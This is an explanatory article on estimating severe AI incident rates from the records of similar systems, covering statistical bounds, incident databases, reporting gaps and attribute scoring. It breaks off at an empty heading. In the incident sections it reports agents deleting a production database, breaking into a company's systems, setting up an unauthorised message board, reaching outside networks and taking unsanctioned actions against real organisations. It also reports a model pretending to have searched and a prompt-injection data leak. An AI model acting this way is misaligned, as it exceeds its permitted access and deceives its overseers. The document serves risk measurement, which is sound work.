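# Estimating rates of rare severe AI incidents from the records of similar systems

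## What is being estimated, and why is the new system's own record not enough?

The severe-incident rate of an AI system is the expected number of seriously harmful events per unit of use, such as a year of operation. A developer deciding on a release, an insurer setting a premium and a regulator setting a limit would all like to know this rate early. It is hardest to estimate then, because a new system has run for only a short time and severe incidents are rare, so the count is usually zero. Reliability engineers had the same problem with new equipment long before AI. One way they dealt with it was to calculate the failure rate of similar existing systems from their records and use it as a starting estimate for the new one.

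### Terms

A *severe incident* is an event whose harm passes a threshold the analyst states in advance, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for such an event, measured in miles for cars, flights for aircraft, and tasks or system-years for AI. One system-year is one installation running for one year, so twenty installations running for six months add up to ten system-years. The *rate*, written λ, is the expected number of severe incidents per unit of exposure.

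The analyst has to choose the unit of exposure and the severity threshold before counting anything, because the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on the unit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of an AI system causing harm in one interaction is usually low, while the chance of it causing harm at least once in a year can be much higher. Deaths and financial losses are easy to count, but Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission concluded it could not put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights. A rate of severe incidents with a threshold in euros therefore covers only part of what the law means by harm.

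A *base rate* is the rate of incidents in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*, before the analyst considers anything particular to the new case. For example, six severe incidents in 400 system-years give a base rate of 0.015 per system-year. Nobody knows a new system's true rate, so the analyst uses a probability distribution over possible rates. This distribution is called the *prior* before the analyst takes the new system's own record into account, and the *posterior* afterwards.

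### From a rate to a probability

The usual way to connect a rate with a count of incidents is the Poisson model. It rests on two assumptions: incidents occur independently of one another, and the rate stays constant. The number of incidents in T units of exposure then has mean λT, and the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = (λT)^k · exp(−λT) / k!

For k = 0 the formula reduces to exp(−λT), so the probability of at least one incident is 1 − exp(−λT). At a rate of 0.015 per system-year, the expected number of incidents over ten system-years is 0.15, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%. Over 100 system-years, the expected number is 1.5 and the chance of at least one is about 78%.

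The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, with queries as the exposure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures, so a one-in-ten-million failure would occur about a hundred times in a billion queries. The paper describes this product as a first approximation for independent events under fixed conditions. It also repeats the analysis under three definitions of failure, because the extrapolated number depends on the definition. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish.

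Both Poisson assumptions are doubtful for AI. Installations of one model share the same weights, so a single flaw can cause incidents in many of them in the same week. Twenty copies run side by side for a year are therefore weaker evidence than twenty separate systems would be. The incident rate can also change as users find new uses for a system and developers update it. The Poisson model is still useful because it shows how little a short record can prove even when the assumptions hold.

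### What a clean record can show

If an AI agent has run for 20 system-years without a severe incident, dividing incidents by exposure gives an estimated rate of zero. That cannot be right as a forecast. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that letting providers report zero whenever nothing has happened gives them a reason to collect less data.

An upper limit does better. The analyst looks for the rate at which a clean record would have been a 5% fluke:

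exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/T

Any rate above the limit would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, and in that sense the record excludes such rates with 95% confidence. For the invented agent, with 20 clean system-years, the limit is 3/20, or 0.15 incidents per system-year. Lowering it to 0.015 would take 200 clean system-years. Under this method, a provider that collects less data gets a higher limit, as it should. Two clean system-years give a limit of 1.5.

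The chance of a clean record at several true rates shows how weak the evidence is.

| True rate per system-year | Chance that 20 system-years pass clean | Chance that 200 system-years pass clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.015 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.15 | 5% | practically nil |

A record of 20 system-years without an incident is likely whether the true rate is 0.015 or 0.0015. It favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, although the higher rate is ten times the lower. As the column for 200 system-years shows, a system whose true rate is exactly 0.015 would complete a test of that length without an incident only one time in twenty. To have a fair chance of passing, a system must be about ten times safer than the test is meant to show. The claim can still be supported after one incident, but the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the test lengthens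 from 200 system-years to about 316.

The conclusion an analyst draws from a record also depends on the prior. Suppose an analyst thinks the agent's rate is either 0.015 or 0.15, with even odds. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed record, 20 system-years without an incident, at that rate (0.74 and 0.05), then rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior probability of the lower rate is then 94%. A colleague who started at nine to one against the lower rate would put it at 62% after seeing the same record. With so little data, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, so the source of the prior matters a great deal.

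### The road-testing calculation

The best-known real case of this problem is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), which asks how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died in American traffic per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give confidence C = 1 − R^n. At rates this low, the result is the same as the Poisson limit. For 95% confidence, the cars need 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

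Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Under the 3/T rule, this record excludes only fatality rates above 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

Estimating the rate itself takes more data than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. For a system with 0.015 severe incidents per system-year, the same precision would take about 6,400 system-years. These requirements are so large because the events are rare. Reported injuries were some 70 times as common as deaths, and a few million miles without one would have been enough to test a claim about the injury rate.

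Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that there was no proven and practical way to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before widespread use. She added that driving on real roads was one of the main ways to make the vehicles safer, but that it put other road users at risk in the meantime.

The RAND calculation starts from no knowledge at all about the cars, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, objected to that. A developer who has run simulations, or has verified a simple backup system that can bring the car to a stop, knows something before the road test begins. Zhao and colleagues did not ask the developer for a full prior, which few could justify. They asked for one statement, a probability θ that the car already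 meets an ambitious target rate ε, and then chose the least favourable prior consistent with it. With no deaths in the test, that prior puts all the remaining probability just above the rate p that the developer wants to exclude, where clean miles count least against it. The miles needed for 95% posterior confidence are then

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If the target is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, a developer who starts out 90% confident of having met it needs 69 million miles, rather than the 275 million in the RAND estimate. A developer who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, and one at 50% needs about 273 million, close to the RAND figure. For the invented agent, with a target of 0.00015, the requirement changes from 200 clean system-years to about 50 at 90% prior confidence and about 350 at 10%.

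Prior evidence can therefore cut the required testing to a quarter, but only if that evidence justifies the 90%, which the formula cannot check. The 90% might be defensible for a car with a simple, separately verified emergency stop, but the developer of a general-purpose AI agent often has no comparable evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also warned that the vehicles change during the test. Developers update the software as they learn from the miles, so the rate changes, and a fatal crash might force a redesign that makes the earlier record obsolete. They allowed the constant-rate model as a first approximation, for instance where an unchanging safety system accounts for most of the car's reliability. Language models are replaced even faster, and strictly speaking, each new version starts with zero exposure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and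 colleagues, 2026) examined four GPT-5-series deployments, all between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Extrapolating from a model's own outputs

Testers can learn about rare failures from the new system alone, without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) relied on the fact that a test query that draws a harmless answer may still have come close to drawing a harmful one. Each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which testers can measure by sampling many answers or by reading the model's output probabilities. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores in the test set, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that one query in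 100,000 would reach, even if the test included only 1,000. In tests of whether a model would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth.

That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and real users' queries follow a different one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the chance that the model's first word was offensive. The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They attribute this to rare kinds of input that occur in deployment but are missing from a small test set. In one of their constructed experiments,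 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast holds, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments. They trained language models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether this would work on the largest systems.

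Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Across 60 predictions, the forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was still a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and found 35.2. They also compared their forecasts with the simplest borrowed rate, which assumes that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories in which the true rate had changed by half or more, it was more accurate in 8. The borrowed rate was less reliable where the new model differed more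 from the old one, roughly as one would expect.

For behaviour that a grader can recognise in the output and that is not too rare, such methods can replace a borrowed rate, and a developer with access to the logs has good reason to prefer them. They are much less useful for severe incidents. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events that never appear in development are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million (by the Poisson formula, the chance is under 10%). They add that old conversations may not reveal dangers that come with a new model's new abilities. Nor can any number of simulated conversations show how often severe incidents occur, because these methods count bad outputs, and a severe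 incident is a harm in the world, which depends on who acts on the output, what the system controls and whether anyone intervenes. Records of actual harm exist only for systems that people have already used.

### Borrowing a rate

Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, set out what reliability engineers do when a component has never failed. They can settle for a pessimistic upper limit or a deliberately vague prior. They can split the system into parts that have failure records of their own, which works for a reactor's pumps and valves and hardly at all for a neural network. Or they can bring in data from similar equipment, which often gives a more accurate posterior than the vague prior does. For AI systems that last option comes down to four steps:

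1. Collect the records of existing systems, both the severe incidents and the exposure in which they occurred, from incident databases that have gaps.
2. Group the systems by measured attributes, such as how autonomously they act and how directly a failure in one part spreads to others, and find the group to which the new system belongs.
3. Pool the group's records into a prior for the new system's rate, then update it with whatever record the new system has.
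4. Adjust the result where experts know of a relevant difference that the attributes do not capture.

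## Which incident records exist, and what do they leave out?

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs a count of incidents, the exposure in which they occurred, and a single severity threshold applied to every entry. Airlines and nuclear plants have kept records of all three for decades, mostly because the law requires it. Most AI records contain only a count, and because it comes from news reports and voluntary disclosures, an unknown share of incidents is missing.

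### Databases built from news reports

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public submit news articles and other reports of harm involving AI, and editors group reports of the same event into a single incident. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which builds its entries by clustering news articles. It covers both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could have led to harm.

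The AIID and the OECD monitor have no fixed unit for counting incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in the United States. From 2024 to 2025, matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID, from 2 to 12, and nearly tenfold in the OECD monitor, from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the monitor's results, the increase was threefold, from 1 case to 3. Some of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025 described one person, but two covered whole populations, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Together, the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

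Severity is better recorded. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes the AIID's incidents and adds severity scores for ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the tracker scores direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, which makes 30 scores per incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale for the same ten kinds of harm. Its lowest level covers minor injuries and financial losses below $10,000. A scale like this lets an analyst set the threshold for a severe incident before counting, but the analyst still has to decide whether inferred harm qualifies, and the scores depend on the quality of the underlying news reports.

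Exposure is missing altogether. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = r · λ · E

Here λ is the true rate, E is the exposure, and r is the share of incidents that end up in the database. A news database supplies only the left-hand side, the number of recorded incidents. Santoro (2026) writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting and detection may have improved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases based on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That may reflect ChatGPT's huge user base and heavy press coverage as much as any danger in OpenAI's models.

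Even with full access to the logs, an analyst would have to choose the unit of exposure. Santoro describes three options for a hospital: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision made with its help, or every patient encounter in which it was active. If 10 patients are harmed in 1,000 encounters, each with 300 AI outputs, the rate is 1 in 100 encounters or 1 in 30,000 outputs. Clinical decisions may be the most meaningful unit, but most electronic health records do not flag which decisions involved AI.

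### Records of agent incidents

AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only producing text, have their own incident catalogue. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting verbatim quotation.

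The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. When a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, someone lost data. When researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, they had no evidence that any customer had suffered. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm, but that percentage depends on who publishes:

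| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same few cases of harm among them, the share would have been about 24% without any change in how agents behaved.

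Differences in how incidents were disclosed can distort comparisons between types of system. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from vulnerability reports and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy level in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from the least autonomous level to the most, so the steep rise disappeared. We therefore can't tell from the registry whether autonomy makes systems more dangerous.

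The registry also has no usable severity threshold. Its information on financial losses was too patchy to analyse, and it counts a malware campaign as one record however many victims there were. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

A smaller collection looks more closely at agents that went beyond their permitted limits. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 such incidents, of which only one occurred in deployment. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training. Bouke writes the chance that an agent breaks its limits in a given attempt as

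e = a · b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. To estimate them, an analyst needs the number of attempts and the number that the environment blocked. The incident reports contain neither, because their authors wrote them after an attempt had succeeded. One breach in 50 attempts and one in 50,000 would produce the same report. In 19 of the 22 cases, moreover, the agent had an open route to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A well-isolated deployment would have a lower b.

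One of the cases yields a relative rate despite the missing denominator. During the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they set up an unauthorised message board. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that unsolved tasks were (0.93/198) / (0.07/700), or 47, times as likely to come up on the board as the others. The total number of tasks discussed cancels out of this ratio. The result suggests that impossible tasks are a strong risk factor, but it gives no absolute rate.

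Disclosure was also slow. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI noticed on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. For the 19 incidents where the months of both the event and its disclosure are known, the median gap was three months and the longest was eleven. A count of agent incidents therefore misses many of the latest ones. An analyst can reduce the error by ending both the incident count and the exposure measurement several months before the present.

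The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a case that gives both the number of incidents and the total number of runs. In late July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across several models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

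This 8% is a rate under test conditions, not in deployment. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The 8% is also not a rate of severe incidents, because the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm. The record contains no known severe incidents in 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about 2.5% per run under those test conditions.

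### Self-driving cars

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report its mileage every year and each collision within ten days, with penalties for not complying. The same companies therefore provide both the number of collisions and the exposure, measured in miles driven.

Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check what a news database, the AIID, picks up. Between 2019 and early 2025, the AIID had at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, so someone who followed only the AIID would have had almost no idea which months had many collisions. Reports reached the AIID 170 days after the event on average, but this delay does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation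 to 0.20 at most. Some of the difference is probably due to scope, because the AIID entries include Teslas with a supervising driver and a few incidents outside California.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of AIID incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell, which they took as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

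California's records are much less informative about severe crashes because, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), most reporting schemes cover far too few miles to show a difference in severe outcomes. RAND gave the same reason.

### What older industries must report

| Industry | Events that operators must report | Severity threshold | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
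| US airlines | Accidents and listed serious incidents | For accidents: death, serious injury or substantial aircraft damage | Departures and flight hours, which airlines report separately |
| US nuclear power | Listed safety events | Depends on the type of event, usually far short of public harm | Hours of reactor operation |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Death or serious injury, except for malfunctions | No general duty to report the number of uses |
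| Norwegian offshore oil and gas | Hazard and accident situations | Depends on the type of situation | Activity figures, for example for helicopter transport |

Aviation comes closest to meeting all three requirements, since the legal definition of an accident includes the threshold and airlines already count their flights. Nuclear operators have equally good exposure data, but severe accidents are so rare that nearly everything they report is a possible precursor, such as an unplanned shutdown. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, also tracks situations associated with major-accident risk. For helicopters, it publishes activity indicators alongside incident indicators.

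For medical devices, the law requires a count of incidents but not of uses. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a study of 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore had to take the number of operations from other sources. Where those sources disagreed, it used the largest number, so that the result would be a lower bound on the chance of an adverse event.

Even aviation has some records that cannot be used to estimate a rate. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots and others voluntarily report safety problems, and Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that these reports cannot show how often such problems occur. The reports are useful for explaining how things go wrong. The AIID and the agent registry are far more like this system than like the accident statistics.

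New laws will give a more complete count of AI incidents, though mainly to regulators. The EU AI Act provides for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a handful of leading developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require the reports to be published.

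### Correcting for unrecorded incidents

If every incident has the same chance r of entering the record, the correction is a division:

true rate = recorded rate / r

Six severe incidents in 400 system-years give a base rate of 0.015 per system-year. If only half of all incidents are recorded, the true rate is 0.03, and if only one in ten is recorded, it is 0.15. For a clean record of T system-years, the upper limit rises from 3/T to 3/(rT), where r is the chance that an incident is recorded. For the invented agent with 20 clean system-years, a one-in-two chance of recording an incident raises the limit from 0.15 to 0.3.

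Missing exposure makes the recorded rate too high, which offsets the effect of missing incidents. If the records cover a share r of the incidents and a share s of the exposure, the true rate is the recorded rate times s/r. When half of each is missing, the errors cancel. Analysts using AI databases usually know neither share. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the unreported share grows. If exposure is fully recorded but r could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the recorded rate of 0.015 means a true rate between about 0.019 and 0.075. Having only six incidents adds further uncertainty to that range.

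Two overlapping lists can sometimes give an estimate of r. Suppose one database holds 40 incidents, another holds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents, so if the two are independent, it probably contains half of all incidents, which puts the total at 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. But AI databases draw on the same newspapers, so a widely reported incident tends to appear in both and an obscure one in neither. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring the number of undisclosed events from the duplicates among their sources.

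Under-reporting does more damage when it differs between systems. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of how often police crash reports mention pregnancy, shows that the distortion in comparing two groups with a rare condition depends on the ratio of their documentation rates. Suppose two AI systems have equal true incident rates, but 80% of the famous one's incidents are recorded and 20% of the obscure one's. The famous system will look four times as dangerous. If an analyst pools their records to estimate a third system's rate, the estimate will depend on how closely journalists followed the first two.

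More severe incidents are also more likely to be recorded. Counting only incidents above a high severity threshold therefore leaves fewer incidents but a more complete record of them. However, the proportion of severe cases in a database will overstate their true proportion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and the database captures 90% of the severe ones and 5% of the rest. It will contain 9 severe incidents and about 50 others, so severe cases will seem to make up about 15% of the total instead of 1%. An analyst who multiplied a reliable overall incident rate from another source by that 15% would overestimate the severe rate about fifteenfold.

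### Estimating missing exposure

Exposure data can be hard to obtain even for ordinary roads. Ohio's records cover 2.9 million crashes on 408,304 road segments between 2013 and 2025, but the state had measured traffic on only 31% of the segments. In *Beyond Empirical Bayes*, Skaug (2026) built a model that estimates the missing traffic and the crash rates together.

One equation predicts a road's traffic from its type, county, width, speed limit and number of lanes. On roads with measured traffic, its typical error is a factor of about 2.3. Another predicts crashes from traffic and road features. Fitting the two jointly lets the crash count inform the traffic estimate, because a road with more crashes than expected probably carries more cars than its width suggests. The model treats each missing traffic figure as a probability distribution, so uncertainty about traffic carries over into the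 crash rate.

The simpler, two-step method fills in the missing traffic figures first and then treats the guesses as data. Skaug tested it and the joint model on 5,000 simulated roads where crashes rose with traffic to the power 0.7, with 70% of the traffic figures hidden. The joint model estimated the exponent at 0.701, while the two-step method estimated it at 0.389, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value. The two-step guesses contain errors unrelated to the crashes, which make the link between traffic and crashes look weaker than it is.

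On the real roads, the exponent ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 depending on road type. Doubling the traffic therefore goes with about 40% to 60% more crashes, not 100%. If AI incidents followed a similar curve, a rate from lightly used systems would be too high for a heavily used one. But they could just as well follow a steeper curve, for instance if wider use attracts more attackers.

Applying the method to AI would require known exposure for at least some systems. Skaug had traffic measurements for 128,021 road segments. The method also assumes that, among roads with the same attributes, whether traffic was measured doesn't depend on how much traffic there was. Skaug considers this plausible for roads but impossible to verify. It is doubtful for AI, because companies choose which usage figures to publish. Joint estimation has another drawback when the incident count is the main evidence of exposure.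 If a dangerous system's usage is unknown, the method will partly attribute its incidents to high usage.

When nobody has measured exposure, analysts use proxies. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that users gave eight tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They describe the result as a measure of reporting relative to tool availability and do not claim that it measures risk.

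### Grading the estimates

Because the sources differ in quality, Mengesha and colleagues propose grading every estimate of harm and exposure in one of four tiers. Tier 1 is for direct measurements from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 is for estimates the analyst builds from partial sources and proxies. Tier 3 is for plausible ranges given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the estimate falls into Tier 4 and the analyst gives no number. The result takes the weaker of the two grades, so a rate based on a Tier 1 incident count and a Tier 3 exposure estimate is graded Tier 3.

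Mengesha and colleagues work through the case of chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with estimates of the number of American chatbot users to get about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly, they estimated that 2.4 million of these conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%. Both estimates are Tier 2.

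The estimated levels of harm are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it described as challenging, so applying those percentages to all conversations of this kind probably overstates the harm. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Such errors largely cancel when two years are compared, provided they stay the same, which is why Mengesha and colleagues classify trends. Even then, after allowing for an error of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, they give only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 32% probability that the trend can't be classified.

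A borrowed rate is a level, not a trend, so constant reporting errors do not cancel out. If the old systems' records contain a fifth of their incidents, the rate for the new system starts out five times too low. The grades still help in deciding which records to borrow from, and the fourth tier allows for the possibility that none is good enough. Mengesha and colleagues also tried the scheme on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where attackers do not announce themselves and failed attempts go unreported. They could not classify even the trend in those cases.

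## How are comparable systems grouped on measured attributes?

Even a complete incident record is useful only if the systems in it resemble the new one. To judge the resemblance, an analyst scores all the systems on the same attributes, calculates how far apart their scores are, and groups systems with similar scores. The calculation takes minutes, but choosing and scoring the attributes takes much longer and is where most mistakes happen.

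### Attributes worth measuring

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the two best-known attributes, coupling and complexity of interaction, in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Complexity of interaction is how hard it is to foresee how the parts of a system will affect one another. Perrow argued that in a complex and tightly coupled system, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that the operators cannot understand as it happens. His chart of industries puts chemical plants, space missions and nuclear power in this category. It classes dams and railways as tightly coupled but simple, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and most factories as simple and loosely coupled.

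Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, adapted Perrow's two attributes to AI and added several others. These are the ones most useful for comparing systems:

| Attribute | Scale | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1 to 5 | How many other components the AI is connected to, and how strongly |
| Complexity of interaction | 1 to 5 | Whether a few observations are enough to predict behaviour, or it can change suddenly |
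| Energy | Low, medium, high | From household appliances, through transport, to nuclear power and space travel |
| Knowledge gap | Low, medium, high | How far the use of a technology has outrun the understanding of it |
| Autonomy | 0 to 3 | From a fixed program, through an image classifier and a goal-seeking agent, to human-level general AI |
| Correctability | 0 to 5 | How easily an operator can fix a failure or switch to a backup |

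Perrow's critics object that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades without a major accident. They attribute this to constant training, redundancy and a culture of vigilance. If they are right, two systems with the same coupling and complexity can have very different incident rates, so an analyst should also score how carefully the operator runs the system. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two views, which holds that coupling changes as staff gradually depart from written procedures. An analyst should therefore date each coupling score and take it from the period when the incidents were counted.

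The score also depends on which of a system's effects the analyst is rating. Williams and Yampolskiy scored the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, twice. For its movement around the house, they rated coupling and complexity as moderate, which gives a medium accident risk in their scheme. For the cleanliness of the floor, they found loose coupling and simple interactions, which give a low risk. They also estimated that the robot could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage if a malicious person controlled it. A footnote added later reports that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free them.

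Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that coupling is hard to classify and that complexity is ultimately subjective, because a process that confuses a newcomer can look simple to an experienced operator. They therefore prefer coarse categories, but these may not separate the systems an analyst wants to compare. Level 2 of their autonomy scale covers any agent that has goals and interacts repeatedly with its environment, and level 3 is reserved for human-level general AI, so nearly every AI agent in use today would score 2. To tell agents apart, an analyst could count the kinds of action each may take without approval, or record the largest sum it may spend.

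### Historical precedents

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, described risks instead of systems. He used seven dimensions: whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from a capable system or a failing one, whether humans or AIs cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the causal path is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of other effects. He scored six catastrophic risks on these dimensions and gave each a historical precedent:

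| AI risk | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States |
| Cyberattack | Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges |
| Sudden loss of control | The 1973 military coup in Chile |
| Gradual loss of control | The 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market |
| Environmental harm | Damage to the ozone layer by refrigerants |
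| Geopolitical conflict | The Cold War |

Chin's precedents help explain how each catastrophe could unfold, but they cannot supply a base rate, and he assigns no probabilities. He chose each precedent, a single event or episode, because it resembles the feared outcome. A reference class also needs the cases in which nothing happened, such as all the years in which elected governments with powerful armies stayed in office.

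### Scoring before counting

The analyst should choose the attributes and finish scoring before looking at the incident counts, because someone who knows a system has had three severe incidents will find it easy to see tight coupling in it.

Choosing the attributes after seeing the incident rates does even more damage. Suppose three systems have high incident rates, three have low ones, and each has an independent 50% chance of having some irrelevant attribute. The attribute has a 2/64 chance, or about 3%, of separating the two groups exactly. An analyst who tries 50 such attributes has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that does, and can probably think of a reason why it matters. Grouping systems by that attribute would fit the past records perfectly but wouldn't help predict future incidents.

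One precaution is to define each score in writing, with an example system, and have two people independently score every system from a description that omits its incidents. If their scores often differ by more than a point, the definitions are too vague.

### Calculating distances

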